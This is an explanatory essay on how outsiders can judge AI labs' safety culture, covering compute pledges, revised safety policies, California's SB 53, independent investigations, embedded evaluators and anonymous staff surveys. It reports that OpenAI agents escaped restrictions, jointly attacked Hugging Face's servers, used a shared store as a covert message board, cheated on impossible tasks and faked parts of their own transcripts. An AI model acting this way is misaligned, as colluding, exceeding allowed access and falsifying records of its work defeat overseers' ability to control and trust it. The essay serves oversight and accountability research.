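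Discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, could produce much better evidence. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, but ignoring and missing are very different accusations. The monitoring logs and staff messages from those weeks would show whether OpenAI ignored an alert, for example because a manager told the engineer who reported it to carry on, or missed it because it sat unread in a queue. Discovery could also turn up the full list of incidents, the reasons for publishing only some of them, and the discussions about running tests with safeguards removed.

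Outsiders may never see most of this. Companies usually hand over sensitive documents on condition that they stay confidential, and the public sees only what the lawyers file openly or show at trial. The state wants court orders, the profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. But OpenAI could settle by agreeing to new safeguards and a payment without admitting anything, which would leave the claim about its culture unproven.

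### Turning a complaint about culture into one that records can settle

Outsiders can compare Leike's complaint about computing power with a number OpenAI promised, but they can't look up whether safety took "a backseat to shiny products", as he put it. When OpenAI announced his group, the Superalignment team, in July 2023, it pledged that over four years it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

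OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share of computing power had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% or 2% of the company's computing power.

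A critic could therefore replace "OpenAI doesn't prioritise safety" with the narrower claim that, between July 2023 and May 2024, OpenAI gave superalignment work far less than a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. This claim is specific enough that the critic can say in advance what would refute it, such as usage logs showing a share of 18%.

Even this claim depends on how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%, which Fortune's sources said it had never explained. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, or 1% or 2% in the early years and most of the rest in the fourth. If the team was getting 2% when OpenAI dissolved it, the company was providing a tenth of what it had promised under the first schedule, but was on track under the second.

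The pledge also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing capacity as the company grows. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its capacity had risen about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity was therefore about 2% of the capacity two years later (20 / 9.5 ≈ 2.1). The pledge's four years don't end until July 2027, so if OpenAI counts safety research by other teams, it could say that it has kept the pledge or soon will. That might be technically correct, even though the researchers were short of computing power in 2024.

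Several internal records would decide the matter:

- the inventory of computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including what Microsoft had promised it
- any memo that defined the 20%
- logs of how much each team used
- the requests each team made, and the replies

The requests matter because usage alone can mislead. A team may have used 2% because it didn't ask for more. If every team at OpenAI got half of what it asked for, the company was short of chips, but if the product teams got 90% and Superalignment got 10%, the company had chosen to favor the product teams.

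None of these records appears to have become public. Outsiders have Leike's statement under his own name and about ten anonymous accounts, some of which may come from the same people. OpenAI could answer them by publishing the percentage the team received. That would reveal little to competitors, so not publishing it should count somewhat against the company. Outsiders can reasonably believe that the team got much less than 20% while it existed, but they can't tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because that depends on a definition it never published.

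### Anthropic's pause commitment, before and after

Outsiders can compare two versions of a published policy without inside help, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the May 2025 version, which described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

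That promise already had an exception. Anthropic said that it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to build an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge the resulting risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the unilateral pause commitments. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports. According to *Time*, the company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

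Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Critics such as Zarkesh think Anthropic gave up a safety commitment because of competition.

Both sides say Anthropic changed the policy because of its competitors, but they disagree about whether that was a good reason. The critics have a strong argument, because a promise to pause is easy to keep until a competitor is about to get ahead, so dropping it for that reason means dropping it when it would have mattered most. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a pause nobody else joins may achieve nothing, and that withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and finding a way around it later.

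The two texts prove that the promise changed, but not whether Anthropic's leaders were thinking mainly about the world's safety or their own market share. Board minutes and early drafts would help, as would knowing whether any model was about to trigger the old rule, because a company deserves more suspicion if it rewrites a rule just before the rule would apply.

Anthropic at least explained its changes, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which gave no clear justification for theirs. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have external teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind first wrote that it would update its safety arguments as it learned more, and later that it "may" do so if necessary. Outsiders can catch such changes by saving old versions and comparing them side by side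 with new ones, since a switch from "will" to "may" is otherwise easy to miss.

### Do the frameworks show whether staff can speak up?

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. A company got 0% if it didn't mention a practice, 50% for a moderately detailed account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

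Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether staff can report problems without fear of punishment.

| Company | Speaking up | Whole framework | What the company promised on speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 34% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, and no nondisparagement terms that impede safety concerns |
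| G42 | 90% | 24% | Clear channels, anonymous reports and prompt replies |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% | Existing channels with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | 16% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government agencies |
| OpenAI | 25% | 33% | A whistleblower policy, without a commitment not to retaliate |

The other seven companies presumably scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues say eight did, which can't be right if OpenAI scored 25%. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which is a reason to be a little wary of G42's 90%.

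These scores measure promises. Stelling and colleagues stress that a company with a detailed document would score higher than one with a thin document, even if its habits were worse. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. Its 75% score for speaking up should therefore reassure outsiders very little.

Even so, the document can settle a few questions. If a manager at Anthropic punished an employee for an anonymous report, she could point to a written promise that he had broken, while an OpenAI employee would have had to look for such a promise outside the company's framework. Such a promise is also easy to add, so when a company omits it for years after its rivals have adopted it, outsiders can reasonably ask why.

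The scores don't cover how many reports the channel receives, how many the company upholds or what happens to the people who file them. Outsiders would need to know this to find out whether people actually speak up. Anthropic's 90% also applies to the May 2025 version of the policy, so anyone relying on the current version should check that it still contains the same promises.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish and report

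SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so an unannounced switch from "would" to "may" could now break the law.

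It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. These reports could help outsiders check claims that launches are rushed, but only if the company says when testing began and which version of the model it tested. A long report may cover weeks of testing on an early version but only a day on the version released to customers.

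The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. If a company promised only to "consider" a measure, a violation would be hard to prove.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents OpenAI reportedly admitted could fall outside both descriptions.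 The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what these summaries should contain. It suggests that companies disclose how much of the work on their training systems a human expert reviews, whether they have tested a model's ability to fool its monitors, and how they plan to respond to worrying behaviour.

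The planned responses would be especially useful for judging safety culture. Suppose a company writes down that it will stop a training run whenever a model gets past its internet restrictions. If that happens and the run continues, the company's priorities are clear. Without the written plan, managers can decide afterwards that the incident wasn't serious enough to stop for.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, sums up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommends whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and reports of harmful incidents alongside companies' own disclosures. SB 53 includes some of each but leaves verification mostly to state officials, so outsiders have to trust that those officials are doing it.

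### What a share prospectus can add

If the prospectus for OpenAI's or Anthropic's planned listing contains a material misstatement, investors who lose money can sue, and they usually don't have to prove that the company lied. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Specific statements to investors are useful evidence because a company can be held liable if, for example, it falsely tells them that an independent committee can block any launch. General statements to investors are little more useful than those made elsewhere, because courts tend to treat phrases such as "we are committed to safety" as too vague for anyone to have relied on.

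Outsiders should compare what the company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. It might say on its website that it will hold back any model that isn't ready, but warn in its prospectus that competition may force it to release models sooner than it would like. The warning deserves more weight because the company included it even though it makes the shares less attractive.

Such warnings can also mislead, because lawyers include every risk they can think of and describe it as something that might happen. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges over such a warning. For more than two years it had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, when it knew that a developer already had. A sentence such as "our models could evade our monitoring" could describe a remote possibility or something that happened last month, so readers should check it against the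 incidents they know about.

A listed company must keep filing reports, and it must disclose a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. But these rules exist to protect investors. If a lab cut its safety tests from two months to one week and nothing went wrong, its profits might well rise, and its filings might never mention the change.

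## What can outside investigators and anonymous staff surveys establish?

An investigator with access to a lab can ask for internal documents and question the people who wrote them. But so far, the labs have chosen which investigators to admit and have had a large say in what those investigators may examine and publish.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed example. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when about 700 AI agents that were supposed to work separately attacked Hugging Face's servers together. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

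The agreement limited the team to seven questions about what the agents did, why they did it and whether they hid it. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed a day earlier in a post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had encouraged the agents to misbehave. The agreement excluded what would have revealed most about safety culture, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company was handling the aftermath. It also excluded earlier incidents during training.

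During the team's first two-day visit, OpenAI gave it about 280 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. The team warned that it couldn't tell how complete this set was. OpenAI later estimated that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and brought the team back with enough data to cover more than 90%. The team learned only then that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. A report written after the first visit would have missed this, even though it would have been just as independent.

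METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, far too little time to read the more than 1,000 transcripts, most of them much longer than a novel. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the attackers. METR caught several of the model's mistakes and couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

The report contains a few facts about OpenAI's practices. Roughly 30% to 40% of the hacking tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, which pushed agents towards cheating. The agents shared a software store that didn't keep them apart, so they used it as a message board. Several OpenAI researchers told the team that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The team had no mandate to find out whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed at the time and carried on, which would matter a great deal if true.

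OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the private version had over a hundred. Since the team had to wait for these redactions, OpenAI could presumably have delayed publication, but it returned the last draft within three days. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

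The team also admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in the future had affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Readers should therefore trust the report's facts more than its tone, including its considerable praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), was astonished by METR's findings but disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which he thought lacked self-reflection, "especially about decision making and safety culture". The agreement didn't allow METR to try to fill that gap.

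### When is a clean report good news?

A favourable review is informative only if a bad lab would have struggled to get one. Suppose a reviewer who is free to investigate anything would find a serious problem at 70% of labs with a poor safety culture and 10% of labs with a good one. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of a third (0.3 / 0.9), which lowers an outsider's estimate of the probability that the culture is poor from 30% to about 13%.

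Now suppose the lab restricts the questions, so that the reviewer would find a serious problem at only 20% of poor labs and 3% of good ones. A clean report lowers the estimate only to 26%. A damning report would count almost as heavily as before, because it is still about seven times as likely at a poor lab as at a good one. Outsiders should therefore take any problems found by a restricted investigation seriously, but infer little from a clean report.

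An unrestricted reviewer could add questions after seeing the evidence, as America's National Transportation Safety Board does when it investigates plane crashes. The board can also subpoena documents. The reviewer would also choose whom to interview, without managers attending or learning the names. At OpenAI, the METR team spoke in depth with nine researchers, whom it had asked to meet because they were investigating the attack. They were the right people to explain the data, but a reviewer interested in launch pressure would need to ask people who work on launches. Those people may be warier now, because OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

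Money is the best-known threat to a reviewer's independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of the company's models for free. METR also has other funders. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so its survival doesn't depend on any single lab's fee.

But METR needs labs to let it in, and an unpaid reviewer who wants another invitation has much the same incentive as a paid one who wants another contract. More donations wouldn't solve this, but a legal right of access for reviewers could, as could a multi-year contract that the lab can't cancel over a report it dislikes.

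### Why staff hold back

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside firms check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. This is narrower than judging whether those frameworks are adequate, so a lab could pass such a review even if Robinson is right that the lab needs the nuclear industry's methods.

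Some employees will probably withhold information from a reviewer or alter it. They may fear their managers or colleagues, or think that speaking up won't change anything. They also want to keep their pay. In one experiment, people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and at an AI lab a launch or a rising share price rewards nearly everybody. The law can also discourage candour. An employee may not know whether her confidentiality agreement lets her talk to a reviewer, and a record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it later.

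Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and a clear statement from managers about what staff may tell the reviewer. A lab can issue such a statement with almost no effort, so outsiders should be suspicious of one that won't. They also suggest bonuses for complying with the framework and penalties for breaking it. These incentives could easily backfire, because an employee who would lose her bonus over a skipped test has a new reason not to mention it.

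Reviewers have reasons to be lenient. Auditors want to keep large clients, especially when there are few of them, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But auditors also want to protect their reputations, which gives them a reason to be strict. Homewood and colleagues think the big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but know little about advanced AI, while evaluators such as METR understand advanced AI but have never conducted a compliance review. They therefore suggest using both. METR employed one of the coauthors, but the paper still points out this lack of experience.

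### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. On 15 October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access.

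Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that standard. Accenture is a harder case because it earns money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, so a harsh report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions. On 5 November, METR published its first big report from inside the company, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report showed how much the power to require redactions matters.

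| | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What AI agents did in the Hugging Face attack | How much AI speeds up the company's research |
| Effort | Three people, six days on site | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | About fifteen employees |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free use of models |
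| Redactions | Little that mattered, beyond what the report notes | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The figures for Anthropic come partly from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions freely, and that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR also had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something important. Because of that right, readers know they are relying on METR's judgment, whereas otherwise they would have had no idea how much of the argument was missing.

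This access did produce one finding about Anthropic's candour. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small, and Anthropic handed over the document that revealed it, but outsiders could not have found it from what the company published.

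METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could have left out this disagreement if it only wanted to be invited back, so including it is some evidence of independence.

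Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. These ties could soften a reviewer's judgment, and they mean that METR isn't fully independent of the other insiders whose accounts an outsider may already have counted. The ties matter less when anyone at the company can reproduce a finding. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

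Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they can still become too close to the people they watch. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks for the Fed, and one employee told him of seeing supervisors start to side with their bank within three weeks. American nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector may stay at one power station, and AI evaluators could also rotate.

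None of this has yet tested Anthropic's safety culture. The company says embedded evaluators will be able to follow its decisions and speak directly to staff, but METR's November reports are about the pace of research and its risks. Anthropic also concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### The December deadline

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings and that work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. METR hadn't seen the report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims, so this isn't an endorsement by METR.

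Both companies will soon have to go further if they keep a promise to the White House. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before it is clear what they should check.

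Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so a company might keep it by hiring a firm that tests models but never asks how managers respond to bad results. To judge how useful the auditors are, outsiders will need to see their contracts, or at least a summary of what they may examine and publish.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who went into OpenAI, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to support such claims. She is probably right about loss of control, but auditors would find some questions about safety culture easier, such as whether a required test finished before a launch.

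### How hospitals and power stations survey their staff

A survey can cover all employees, not just the few an auditor interviews. Researchers usually use the term "safety climate" for what such surveys measure, which is employees' shared view at a given time of how much safety matters where they work. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the measure in 1980 with a questionnaire for workers at 20 Israeli factories.

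The American government's patient safety survey is one of the most widely used. Hospital staff say how far they agree with statements such as "Hospital management seems interested in patient safety only after an adverse event happens", and how many safety incidents they have reported in the past year. The 2018 results covered about 380,000 people at 630 hospitals, with an average response rate of 54%. On average, 82% gave favourable answers about teamwork in their unit, but only 47% did about whether staff can admit mistakes without suffering for it. A hospital can compare its results with those of other hospitals and compare its own wards with each other.

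Reasonable evidence links the scores to accidents. In Zohar's 2000 study of 53 work groups at one manufacturing company, groups with better scores had fewer minor injuries over the next five months. All the groups had the same employer, so company policy can't explain the difference. In 2010 Russell Mardon and colleagues compared patient safety scores with complications at 179 American hospitals. Hospitals with better scores tended to have fewer complications, but only 7 of the 15 relationships tested were statistically significant. In a 2014 study of nearly all American nuclear plants by Stephanie Morrow and colleagues, better scores were associated with better safety performance in the same year, but the evidence about later performance was weaker.

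Accidents may also lower survey scores, because people who have just seen one think less of their employer's safety. When Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined the available studies in 2010, past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. In aviation, where crashes are very rare, a 2011 review by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found little evidence connecting survey scores with accidents. Similarly, nobody can check an AI lab's survey scores against catastrophes that haven't happened, so researchers would have to compare them with smaller failures, such as agents escaping their restrictions.

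No outside body appears to have published a survey of safety culture among staff at the leading AI labs. Anthropic has surveyed its own employees about how they use its models, and cited the results in a risk report. METR (2026) thought those results provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. It also pointed to its earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. In one METR experiment, published in 2025, experienced programmers who had no good way to measure AI's effect on their speed sincerely thought it had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

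### A survey for AI labs

A university could run the survey, with money from a fund that no single lab can cut off. It would survey every employee and long-term contractor at each lab, and everyone who had left in the past year, because the most worried people may already have gone. The labs would supply complete staff lists so outsiders would know how many people had not replied. Everyone would have the same fortnight to answer the same questions.

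Most survey questions should be about particular events, because staff have less room to differ about whether something happened than about how worrying it was. Anthropic, for example, recruits people who worry about AI, so its staff might sound more anxious than those of a more careless lab.

| A question about mood | A better question about events |
|---|---|
| Does the company take safety seriously? | In the past year, did you see a launch go ahead before a required test had finished? |
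| Do you feel able to raise concerns? | When you last raised a safety concern, what happened next? |
| Do safety teams get enough support? | How much of the computing power that your team asked for last quarter did it receive? |
| Do you trust the monitoring of AI agents? | Did you see a serious alert that nobody investigated within a day? |

Each survey question should include an answer option for people who weren't in a position to know. The survey should also ask roughly when an event happened, so that 30 reports of the same rushed launch aren't mistaken for reports of 30 different launches.

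Anonymity is hardest to protect in small teams. Suppose six members of a ten-person team reply, and the results show that one of them reported seeing the manager override a failed test. The manager can probably guess who it was. The university should publish no figure based on fewer than ten replies, which in practice rules out separate results for a team of ten. It could combine that team's results with those of other teams at the lab that do similar work. It must also avoid publishing results for a department of 40 alongside results for three of its four teams, since anyone could then work out the fourth team's answers by subtraction.

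For the riskiest questions, the university could use a variant of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads she answers yes, whatever the truth, and if it lands tails she answers honestly. Then:

true share of yes = 2 × share who answered yes − 1

If 60% answer yes, the true figure is about 20%. Even if a manager discovered that a particular employee had answered yes, there would be only a one in three chance that yes was her true answer. But with 100 replies, the method raises the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to about 19, so it suits surveys of whole labs better than surveys of departments.

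### What a 35% response rate would show

Suppose 350 of a lab's 1,000 employees reply to an anonymous survey, and 105 of them, or 30%, say they saw a launch go ahead before a required test had finished. A pollster might give that figure a margin of error of about four points, but the margin accounts only for chance. The bigger problem is that the 350 people chose to reply and may differ from the 650 who didn't.

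If none of the 650 people who didn't reply saw a rushed launch, the true figure is 10.5%. If all of them did, it is 75.5%. Even if every reply was honest, the survey guarantees only that the figure lies within this range. Less extreme assumptions narrow it. If people who saw a rushed launch were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true figure is about 18%, and if they were half as likely, it is about 46%.

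A survey with a 35% response rate can support the claim that rushed launches happen. At least 105 people say they saw one, far more than the handful of critics who usually speak in public, and they had no prospect of fame. But the survey can't show what most employees think, so a lab would be misusing it if it announced that 70% of its staff had seen no rushed launches.

The university could narrow the range by choosing 100 of the 650 at random and trying much harder to get replies from them, for example by offering to pay, which worked in the experiment on employer reviews. If 80 of the 100 replied and their answers looked like those of the first 350, outsiders could be fairly confident in the 30%.

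Comparing labs' survey results is risky if their response rates differ. A lab where 70% reply may have a more open culture than one where 35% do, or its managers may have pressed everyone to take part.

### Won't the labs just prepare?

Labs will prepare for audits, and some of that preparation is welcome. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. The public is safer if a lab finishes its overdue tests because auditors are coming.

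Preparation for a review is worrying when it changes only what the reviewer sees. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The fraud came to light after researchers tested the cars on ordinary roads. After a 2025 review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk, METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been reliable if a company had tried to game them.

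Auditors can make it harder for a lab to appear safer than it is by picking past launches at random and asking for records made before anyone knew of the audit. To mislead them, the lab would have to forge old test logs, which is a much more serious step than tidying up an upcoming launch. Auditors can also choose which employees to interview at short notice, and include former employees, whom the lab can't easily coach.

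Coaching employees on their answers works best when the questions are vague. Managers can remind everyone before a survey that the company cares about safety, and some people will then say that it does. It is harder to get hundreds of people to deny that a particular launch went ahead before its tests had finished, especially if an auditor may later look at the logs. The survey could also ask whether anyone had suggested how to answer. But outsiders shouldn't assume that coaching would leak. OpenAI kept its exit agreements secret for years even though hundreds of people knew about them.

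Investigators would be harder to fool if they used both the survey and the audit, because each could expose gaps in the other. If 40 people say that an alert went uninvestigated in March, the auditor knows which month's logs to request. If the logs show several ignored alerts and nobody on the monitoring team mentioned one, the auditor has a reason to ask whether the team was afraid to report them.

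## How should an outsider judge the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026?

Until auditors and survey researchers get that kind of access, outsiders have to judge most disputes from what each side chooses to publish. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three replied that they had followed the company's norms, and Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety first. OpenAI's files are private, but someone with access to them could probably settle half of the argument quickly.

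### From a news story to three dismissals

The trouble seems to have started with a story that The Information, a technology news site, published on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes it as a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is planning to misbehave. They call the degree to which this works "monitorability". OpenAI reportedly treated the story as a possible leak and looked for the source.

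Suspicion fell on these three for understandable reasons. Before they joined OpenAI, they had started a position paper on monitorability with people from across the industry. Once there, they campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to scrutiny, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

In September, OpenAI's security team called the employees who were later dismissed into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, reportedly with messages set to disappear. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs.

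OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the newspaper's first version named nobody and the names were added later, citing anonymous sources.

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking to The Information and said that the way OpenAI had dismissed them was frightening their former colleagues. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable, to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and to honour Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They feared that OpenAI would use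 their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR.

OpenAI answered on X the next morning. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its claim that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but didn't name any.

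### Three people and three reasons

Each of the three gave a different account of what they had supposedly done wrong.

| | Reason for the dismissal, as the person reported it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening the email within minutes |
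| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on commitments between companies, with senior support, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

No one disputes that OpenAI investigated the three and dismissed them, or that dealing with outsiders was a large part of Korbak's and Balesni's work. Wang also accepts that she opened a sensitive email from an executive's account. That admission is very probably true because it doesn't help her.

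Korbak's account of why the dismissals happened conflicts with the company's. He said OpenAI told him the reason in a meeting but never in writing, and the company has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. Only the people in that meeting know what OpenAI's head of safety told him.

They also disagree about whether he and Balesni had permission. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak followed them "as they then stood". Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but no settled rule about what to tell an investigator it had invited in.

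The letter relies heavily on norms, which can differ from policy. If OpenAI's staff had talked freely to outside researchers for years, the three could have behaved just like their colleagues and still have broken a policy that nobody enforced.

What they shared is even less clear. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the *Wall Street Journal* referred to model designs. The reports also differ on who received it. Early reports mentioned an unnamed safety organisation, then Korbak mentioned METR, and later the *Wall Street Journal* named Greenblatt. Redwood had supplied one of the three outside investigators of the break-in, so some contact between its staff and OpenAI's was legitimate.

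According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak can't have meant this quite literally, because he was there to help METR's investigators, who came to see things that weren't public. He presumably meant that he shared only what he was allowed to, and whether that is true again depends on what the policy permitted.

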